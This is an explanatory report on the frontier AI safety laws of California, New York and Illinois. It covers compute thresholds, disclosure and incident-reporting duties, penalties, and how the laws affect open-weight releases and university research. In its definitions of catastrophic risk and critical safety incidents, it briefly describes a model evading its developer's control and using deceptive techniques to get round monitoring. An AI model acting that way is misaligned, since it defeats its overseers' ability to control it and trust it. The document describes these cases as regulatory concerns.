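# State frontier AI safety laws and their effects on open research and publication

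## What are state frontier AI safety laws, and what is meant by open research?

State frontier AI safety laws are US state statutes that regulate the developers of the largest AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one. Broadly, the three laws require these developers to publish how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. California enacted the first in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill.

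Critics have argued since 2024 that state frontier AI safety legislation discourages open research. They worry that universities, non-profits and companies will release fewer models and publish less if a state can penalise them over what a model might do. Whether they are right depends partly on what the laws cover and partly on what "open research" means.

### Models, compute and weights

State frontier AI safety laws concern foundation models, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can then drive many different applications. The language model behind a chatbot is a familiar example. A developer trains such a model with software that feeds it enormous quantities of text, split into tokens (a short word is often one token), checks its prediction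 of each next token, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training uses. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. For language models a common rule of thumb is

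C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 6 arises because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the software works out the correction. So a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The three state laws apply to models above 10^26, roughly sixteen times as much. With the same text, a model would need about 1.1 trillion weights to get there.

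"Frontier" has a looser meaning outside the statutes, and a model that researchers call frontier can fall far below the legal threshold. Bommasani and colleagues use the word for the most capable foundation models of the day, and their examples from March 2025 include QwQ-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. By the rule of thumb, QwQ-32B would pass the threshold of 10^26 operations only after training on about 520 trillion tokens, roughly 35 times the amount in the example above.

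Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on much less data, to change its behavior or improve it at some task. It takes far less compute than the original training. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/200,000 of the legal threshold. But California adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and other modifications to that of the original training, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

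### Open research and publication

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on what the developer releases. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their best-known models through a website or an API. A researcher can question such a model and measure its answers, and can sometimes pay to fine-tune it on the company's machines. The company keeps the weights, sets the terms of use, and may change or withdraw the model during a study.

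With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them. Researchers can therefore do work that an interface rules out, such as examining the calculations inside the model as it processes a sentence, or repeating an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Once the weights are released, the developer has no way to recall or switch off copies on other people's computers.

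A developer can release a model's weights but keep the training data and code private. Outsiders then cannot check what the model learned from or repeat the training. Fully open research releases the data, code and weights together, as the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has done with its OLMo models. People in the policy debate often call both "open source", although the difference matters a good deal to scientists.

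"Open research and publication" covers several activities. Universities and non-profits train their own models. Developers, from large companies to individuals, release model weights. Researchers study models built by others, for example by fine-tuning them or trying to break their safeguards. Authors, including AI company staff, publish papers, and those staff may know things about the largest models that outsiders can't find out.

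A law can affect one of these without affecting the rest, or affect one indirectly through another. Suppose a state imposed burdensome requirements on any company that releases the weights of a very large model. A university group that only studies such models would have no obligations under the law, but if the company responded by offering its next model only through an interface, the group would no longer have the weights it needs for its research.

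### Bans and chilling effects

A direct ban forbids an act, and readers can find it in the text of the statute. A chilling effect occurs when people give up a lawful activity because they fear liability or cost, or because they cannot tell whether the law forbids it.

A university group might fine-tune an open-weight model and want to post the new weights. No statute forbids this, but the university's lawyers may be unsure whether the group now counts as a developer under some state's law. If finding out would cost more than the release seems worth, the group may publish its paper but withhold the weights. Other researchers then cannot use the new model, even though nobody has broken a law and no official has enforced one.

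Evidence for a chilling effect is hard to get because a release that never happened usually leaves no record. One can ask researchers what they held back, but they may misreport their reasons. One can also compare releases before and after a law took effect, preferably against those of similar developers the law does not cover, but companies also withhold weights and papers to protect a commercial lead. Without some such evidence, an argument that a law could chill research remains a prediction about behaviour, even if the mechanism is plausible.

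### From the SB 1047 veto to three state laws

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers before they began training a large model. The same month, he asked three scholars to advise the state on governing generative AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group published a draft of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June 2025.

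The disclosure approach in the enacted laws comes mainly from the report, although Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote it, backed no particular bill. They started from what an international panel of AI scientists had called the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose measures that prove useless, while one that waits for proof may wait too long. They therefore favoured policies that produce evidence. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and at the time they disclosed little of what they knew. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the report cites, major developers' average disclosure scores were 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models once in use.

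Many AI companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but Bommasani and colleagues drew on the history of other industries to argue for requiring disclosure by law. Tobacco companies suppressed research on their own products. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. The report explicitly declines to attribute the same motives to AI companies, rightly, because two cases from other industries are weak evidence about this one. The cases show that a company can keep its knowledge of a hazard private for a long time, but not how much a disclosure law would help. Bommasani and colleagues concede that the effects of transparency are diffuse and often difficult to measure, and that disclosure can conflict with security and fair competition.

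They recommended public disclosure of safety practices and pre-deployment testing, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harms that appear after release. They wanted governments to be able to revise or replace the thresholds that decide who is covered. The proposal that bears most directly on independent research was for "safe harbors", which would legally protect outsiders who test a company's models.

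Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law adopts much of what the report recommended, including published frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It also calls for a public computing cluster. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the law lists no safe harbour for outside evaluators.

New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, with heavier penalties than California's law. The act has two versions because New York governors can negotiate substantial changes with the legislature when they sign a bill, known as chapter amendments. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the amended text followed on 27 March 2026, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. Illinois completed the group on 6 July 2026, when its governor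 signed SB 315. Connecticut's SB 5, a general AI law that Governor Ned Lamont also signed in 2026, deals with frontier developers more narrowly.

Critics' objections from 2024 are almost always to SB 1047, and those from the summer or autumn of 2025 may well concern the first version of the RAISE Act. Neither text is the law today, so these objections may not apply to the enacted statutes and need to be checked against them.

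### Federal law and pre-emption

The states acted because Congress had not. When Newsom signed SB 53, he cited "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", and the Utah state representative Doug Fiefia made the same argument at a Washington panel on 1 December 2026 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). A valid federal statute could override the state laws, which is called pre-emption, but no such statute existed as of early December 2026. The attempts so far consist of an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed agency statement (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

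President Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directs the secretary of commerce to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. This objection to states forcing companies to speak is different from the researchers' complaint about a chilling effect, in which people stop speaking.

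ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order. The Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, but Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled. There appears to be no comparable federal suit against the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws.

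Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws without a federal replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026 proposed a three-year freeze, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that draft and then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

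The July version would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that reverses much of this. It would make federal law a minimum standard and let more protective state laws stand.

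The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan may now advance the revised bill without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. But at the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

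## What do the laws of California, New York and Illinois require?

The three laws share most of their wording. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that New York's March 2026 amendment moved the RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53. Illinois modelled SB 315 on both, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). We can therefore follow one model from the start of training to its release and note where the states differ.

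The duties below come from the statutory texts: AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amendment that replaced the original version; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315 as enacted). SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives the start of 2027 as the effective date for the other two laws. That is correct for New York, but Illinois delays two of its main requirements until 2028.

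### Duties of every frontier developer

Suppose a start-up with annual revenue of $80 million begins to train a general-purpose language model and plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations. That is twice the legal threshold, so the model will be a "frontier model" in all three states, and the start-up becomes a "frontier developer" when training begins. At that point, it does not have to file anything with any state, including a notice that it is training a model, a description of its data or a safety plan.

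The developer's first fixed deadline comes when it deploys the model. Under the statutes, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets outsiders use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Selling access through an API and posting the weights for anyone to download both count as deployment, but giving outside testers access mainly to evaluate the model does not.

On or before the day of release, the start-up must publish a transparency report on its website. The report must give the company's web address and a way to contact the company, the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output (text or images, for example) and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Many developers already publish a model card or system card with each model, and one that contains these facts satisfies the law. A start-up of this size does not have to publish anything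 about its training data, its methods or the model's dangers. If it later releases a substantially modified version, it must publish a report for that version too.

From the start of training, the start-up must also report critical safety incidents and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The scope of these duties depends on the legal definition of "catastrophic risk", which is narrower than its ordinary meaning.

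### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on a frontier model must contribute materially to the harm. The harm itself must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. And in that incident the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
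- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under this definition, a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly bad medical advice poses no catastrophic risk, because the injuries do not arise from one incident of a listed kind. A fall in share prices, however large, does not count as property damage. The laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

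The most important exclusion for researchers covers information in a model's output that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from somewhere other than a foundation model. Such information does not count towards catastrophic risk, so a model that repeats a chemistry textbook's account of nerve agents does not add to that risk as the laws define it. The exclusion is harder to apply to a model that collects and corrects steps from forty papers and sets them out as a working procedure. Every fact in the procedure may be public, but perhaps nobody has published the procedure itself in a similar form. The statutes do not define how similar the public version must be, and a court might have to decide.

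A critical safety incident is any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

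Deception is the only one of the four that a developer must report before any harm has occurred. If thieves copy the start-up's weights and nobody is injured, none of the three states requires a report. Deception does not count if it happens during a test designed to provoke it, so a company can run such tests for safety research and publish what it finds without having to file an incident report each time.

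California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours, starting from reasonable belief. If the start-up learns enough at noon on 1 March to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, it must report to New York and Illinois by noon on 4 March. If that also counts as discovery, it must report to California by 16 March.

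When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California and New York laws both make the ordinary deadline "subject to" this rule, which leaves some doubt about whether the urgent warning replaces the ordinary report. In New York, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, treats the two duties as separate, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

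An incident report can be short, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description. The states' reporting forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports. All three states exempt developers' reports from public-records requests, so outside researchers will probably learn about incidents mainly from the agencies' anonymized summaries. The agencies must prepare these each year, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

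California and New York may accept compliance with a future federal incident-reporting standard instead of compliance with their own rules, if the federal standard is at least as strict. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal standard must also require comparable independent audits.

### Disclosure statements for large developers

Now suppose the same model comes from a company with $2 billion in revenue. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The company therefore has all the start-up's duties and several more, one of which begins before training.

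Illinois forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model, even partly within the state, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), uses the same three verbs. Because both rules cover "develop", a large frontier developer must file before training a model in either state, even if it never plans to release the model. California has no such rule.

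The statement must give the company's business names, office addresses, main owners and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company has to list only owners of 50% or more. The statutory list includes nothing about a model's design, capabilities or risks, but both statutes also require "all the information" that the agency asks for, so the official forms could require more.

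Illinois requires large developers to renew their filings every year, and New York every two years. Both require earlier renewal if a model's ownership or the filed information changes materially. The states divide the cost of running their programs among the large developers and publish a list of those that have filed. A company that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and Infobae reports that companies must register by 1 January 2027.

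### The frontier AI framework

A large developer must also write and publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statutes in all three states list the same ten subjects for the framework.

The company must explain which capabilities would make a model dangerous enough to pose a catastrophic risk, and how it checks for them. It must also explain how it reduces the risk, and how it reviews the results before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself. Finally, it must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents the company's oversight.

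The company must also describe how it uses third parties to assess its models and safeguards, and how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry practice. It must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering. For open models, this last requirement does not cover weights that the company has chosen to publish.

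The last two concern the framework itself. The company must describe the internal governance that puts the framework into practice and say when it will update the framework. It must also explain how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.

The statutes set no standard for any of these subjects. A company could choose a very high threshold for danger and promise modest safeguards, and its framework might still cover every subject on the list. New York's wording is slightly more demanding. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" them. The words "in detail" may give New York a better ground for objecting to a vague document. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act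 to Align More Closely with California* calls the Californian and New York frameworks identical, which is true of the subjects they cover but not of this wording.

The company must follow the framework it writes, and failing to do so is itself a violation. If it promises that outside experts will test whether each new model could help people make biological weapons, and then releases a model without that test, it has broken the law, even though no state law requires the test. This makes voluntary commitments enforceable, but it also gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less.

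The company can change its framework without anyone's consent. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statutes set no standard for the justification.

### Internal use, release and audits

A company may use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Large developers must therefore send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the company can set that schedule itself, but in New York DIGIT must agree to it. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's current guidance specifies quarterly deadlines. The summaries are confidential, so this duty does not force a company to publish research on an unreleased model.

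When a large developer releases a model, its transparency report must include everything in the start-up's report, plus summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how much third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its framework. Illinois requires these summaries in a machine-readable format. The laws require only summaries, so a company need not publish its test questions or raw results, and outside scientists may not be able to repeat the tests.

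Only Illinois requires an independent audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first becoming a large developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can insist on precautions such as a ban on taking copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

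The audit covers compliance with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, statements and redactions. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls. The statute does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and a company with weak commitments could pass the audit by keeping them.

Illinois also postpones its framework requirement to 1 January 2028, so during 2027 a large developer's transparency report there must summarize assessments made under a framework that the state does not yet require. This may matter little in practice, since large developers covered by the California or New York law will need a framework anyway.

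### False statements, redactions and whistleblowers

All three laws forbid a frontier developer of any size from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. They also forbid a large developer from making such a statement about its compliance with its framework. Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

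Suppose company scientists publish a paper concluding that their model cannot help a novice make a dangerous virus, and a university group later shows that it can. The exception should protect the company if the scientists ran sensible tests and believed the results, but probably not if they left out a test that suggested the model could help. As written, the ban could apply to a company's research papers and blog posts, because it is not limited to the documents the laws require.

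A developer may redact the documents it publishes under these laws where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This lets a company withhold instructions that could help an attacker. A company might also redact too much as trade secrets, and outside Illinois no auditor will routinely see what it removed.

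California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but the main protections apply only to "covered employees", staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for reporting either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's safety rules, and may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to each person who reports a concern.

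These provisions protect reports to state and federal authorities and to people inside the company who have the power to act on them. They do not mention journalists, conferences or scientific journals. A safety researcher who posts the same findings online would need some other legal protection.

California and Illinois also differ in how they help employees who go to court. In California, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Illinois left out that rule but amended its general Whistleblower Act, which now forbids employers to retaliate against any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI law. The amendment doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so it may protect an employee who makes a violation public. New York's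 act has no whistleblower provisions, but it leaves rights under existing law intact.

### Penalties and differences between the states

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
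| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
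| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years; $1,000 a day for failure to file | Every year; $1,000 a day for failure to file |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

Penalties depend on the severity of the violation. The maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it, although penalties for separate violations could add up. Private citizens cannot sue for these penalties.

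All three laws require the start-up to publish a transparency report and to report incidents, but their main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. For example, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) limits the penalty to cases "where a large frontier developer fails" in one of the listed duties. A start-up that ignored its duties would still break the law, but a state would need another legal basis for punishing it. California's whistleblower rules are an exception, because they allow court action against a frontier developer of any size.

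To help researchers directly, SB 53 also sets up a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Four of the members represent universities, other research institutions and national laboratories. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it.

### What none of the laws requires

None of the three laws requires a licence for a particular model. The disclosure statement in New York and Illinois comes closest, because a large developer cannot lawfully develop a frontier model there without one. But neither statute gives the agency any grounds for refusing a properly completed statement, or any role in judging the model. The requirement is more like company registration, though a lapse makes continued development unlawful.

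Developers do not need approval before they publish anything, including research papers. A company can post its transparency report and its model's weights at the same time, and no official has to read either first.

The laws can delay the release of a model's weights only by enforcing a limit that the company set in its own framework. If a company promises in its framework not to release the weights of a model above a certain level of capability, releasing them anyway would violate all three laws once the Illinois framework rule takes effect. However, the company could amend the framework first and publish its reasons within 30 days.

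The laws also do not require developers to be able to shut down their models. Open-weight developers could not meet such a requirement for copies they had already released. New York may revisit the question. Governor Hochul raised the idea of an AI "kill switch" in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) describes it as one of several possible extensions to the law.

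DIGIT can expand some duties without a new statute. The RAISE Act authorizes it to make rules to implement the act and to consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as more information after an incident. These powers concern disclosure by developers. The act does not mention any power to stop a release, so a kill-switch requirement would probably need new legislation.

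## Which researchers and which open models do the laws cover?

The laws cover very few researchers and probably no open-weight model released so far. They apply to people and organizations that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a training run of that size probably costs more than $100 million. A university group that trains a smaller model, or only tests one that somebody else trained, has no duties under the laws. It is harder to tell whether they cover a rich university that trains a frontier model itself or a small laboratory that modifies someone else's.

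### Estimating training compute

Many large open-weight models have a mixture-of-experts design, which processes each token with only a few of the model's many groups of weights, or "experts". For these models, N in the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND has to be the number of active parameters (the weights used for a given token), not the total number.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two Japanese models, both trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens, that illustrate the difference. The first uses all of its 8.59 billion parameters on every token, and training it took about 5.4 × 10^23 operations. The second has 32 billion parameters, nearly four times as many, but uses only 3.83 billion on each token. Training it took about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, less than half as many as the first.

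Now take a model that uses all of its 32 billion parameters, with 6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

The legal threshold is about 87 times higher. The formula also works backwards. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to the newsletter writer genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. To reach the threshold, a model with that many active parameters would need

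D = 10^26 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 tokens,

or about 340 trillion. For comparison, the American company Thinking Machines Lab used 45 trillion tokens for Inkling, an open-weight model it released in July 2026, as Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, notes.

The table adds Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using figures from the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, it uses an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models.

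| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | How many times higher the threshold is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 (smaller model) | 8.59 billion | 10.5 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 | 185 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 34 |
| Inkling | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | about 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 |

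Llama 3.1-405B comes closest to the threshold of any open-weight model, although it dates from 2024. Inkling is two years newer but took less than a third of the compute, because only a small part of it is active at any time. So open-weight models have not moved steadily towards the threshold as they have improved.

The formula covers training on existing data but not reinforcement learning, which developers commonly add afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, software scores them, and training shifts the weights towards the better attempts. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it about 6N, or roughly 8N in total. All three statutes count this compute. Inkling would need about 270 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning to reach the threshold, so leaving it out probably doesn't change Inkling's status, but it could matter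 for a model that starts closer to the threshold.

Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, is harder to classify. It has 104 billion active parameters, according to Moonshot AI's information page, *Kimi K3*. By the formula, it would need about 160 trillion tokens of ordinary training to reach 10^26, ten times as many as K2 had. But Moonshot also used large-scale reinforcement learning. It trained nine specialized "teacher" versions, then a single model to reproduce what they could do, as genaiassembling describes. The statutes don't make clear whether the compute used to train the teachers counts toward the final model's total. K3 is probably still below the threshold, but its parameter count alone isn't enough to establish that.

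### What 10^26 operations cost

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision common in training. In practice, a training run might achieve 40% of that, or about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 70 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Finishing in 100 days would require about 29,000 chips running nonstop.

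If a GPU-hour costs $2, the run costs about $140 million. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, because rental prices vary and newer chips do more work per dollar, but other figures are of the same order of magnitude. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts the cost of 10^23 operations at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. At the same rate, 10^26 operations would cost hundreds of millions or more at 2024 prices. The first version of New York's RAISE Act combined the 10^26 threshold with a minimum compute cost of $100 million, according to MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation (*New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

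Developers spend most of their research computing budget on work other than the final training run, such as experiments (Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The statutes count the original training run and later modifications of the model, so separate experiments on small models should not bring anyone closer to the threshold.

Academic budgets are much smaller. MultiState reports that New York's 2025 budget gave $90 million in capital grants to Empire AI, a consortium of the state's universities and research institutions with a shared computing center. The grants are for equipment and buildings that many research groups will share for years, yet they total less than the estimated cost of a single run at the threshold.

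Even projects with government support fall well short of 10^26 operations. The South Korean model A.X K2 is part of a national program to build AI models at home. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or about 860,000 GPU-hours. If each chip sustained 40% of a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, the same chips would need almost seven years to reach 10^26.

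### How many models exceed the threshold

Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought had used at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold. Only two had estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Epoch called the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and thought the true value could be as low as 5 × 10^25. It gave no estimate for several other leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

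The count has probably risen since. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) put it at "only a handful" in July 2026, without naming any models. Projections made in 2025 were higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025) extrapolated trends in investment, chip prices and the number of notable models released each year to project about 30 models by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by the start of 2030 (range 61 to 528). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used a different model of how developers divide compute among their releases, and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

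The number of regulated organizations is much smaller than these model counts because one company can release several frontier models. Epoch AI counted only "notable" models that are publicly known, and did not count later versions built on the same training run. A state might treat some of those versions as new or substantially modified models that need their own transparency reports.

Outsiders may find it hard to check which developers exceed the compute threshold, because transparency reports don't have to disclose a model's training compute. The lists of registered large developers in New York and Illinois will help a little by showing which companies regard themselves as covered. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. According to the text in AGORA, the department must consider whether outsiders could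 verify a developer's status and whether developers can know their status before they start training. It must also consider the views of academics and the open-source community.

Grok 3 is the model most likely to become the first open-weight model above the threshold. When xAI released Grok 2's weights in August 2025, Musk promised to release Grok 3's in about six months, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. He confirmed the plan in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). No release appears to have been confirmed since. Unless xAI has released it, or some developer has used far more compute than its published figures suggest, no open-weight model is yet a frontier model under the three laws.

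### Universities and public laboratories

Of the three states, only New York has an express academic exemption in the current provisions described here. Its act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities "in New York state" to the extent that they conduct academic research on AI models, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026). The act also exempts the Empire AI consortium by name.

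The RAISE Act's exemption covers research at certain institutions. Columbia University could train a frontier model for research without any duties under the Act, but the exemption would not cover a company that its professors founded to sell the model. If a company trained the model jointly with Columbia, the exemption would not cover the company's own part of the work. As written, the clause also leaves out universities in other states and independent non-profits such as the Allen Institute for AI.

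California has no general exemption for universities, as MultiState notes. SB 53's definitions do not specify whether "person" includes a public body, so the University of California, which belongs to the state, might argue that it is not a "person" and therefore cannot be a frontier developer. Stanford could not make that argument because it is private.

The Illinois General Assembly's text defines "person" to cover individuals, companies, associations and any other "nongovernmental organization". The University of Illinois is a state institution, so it appears to fall outside the act, while Northwestern University, which is private, falls within the definition. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) has the same limit, so New York's public universities may have two grounds for exemption. A government laboratory run by a private contractor would be harder to classify.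 For example, the federal government owns Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, but a company controlled by the University of Chicago operates it.

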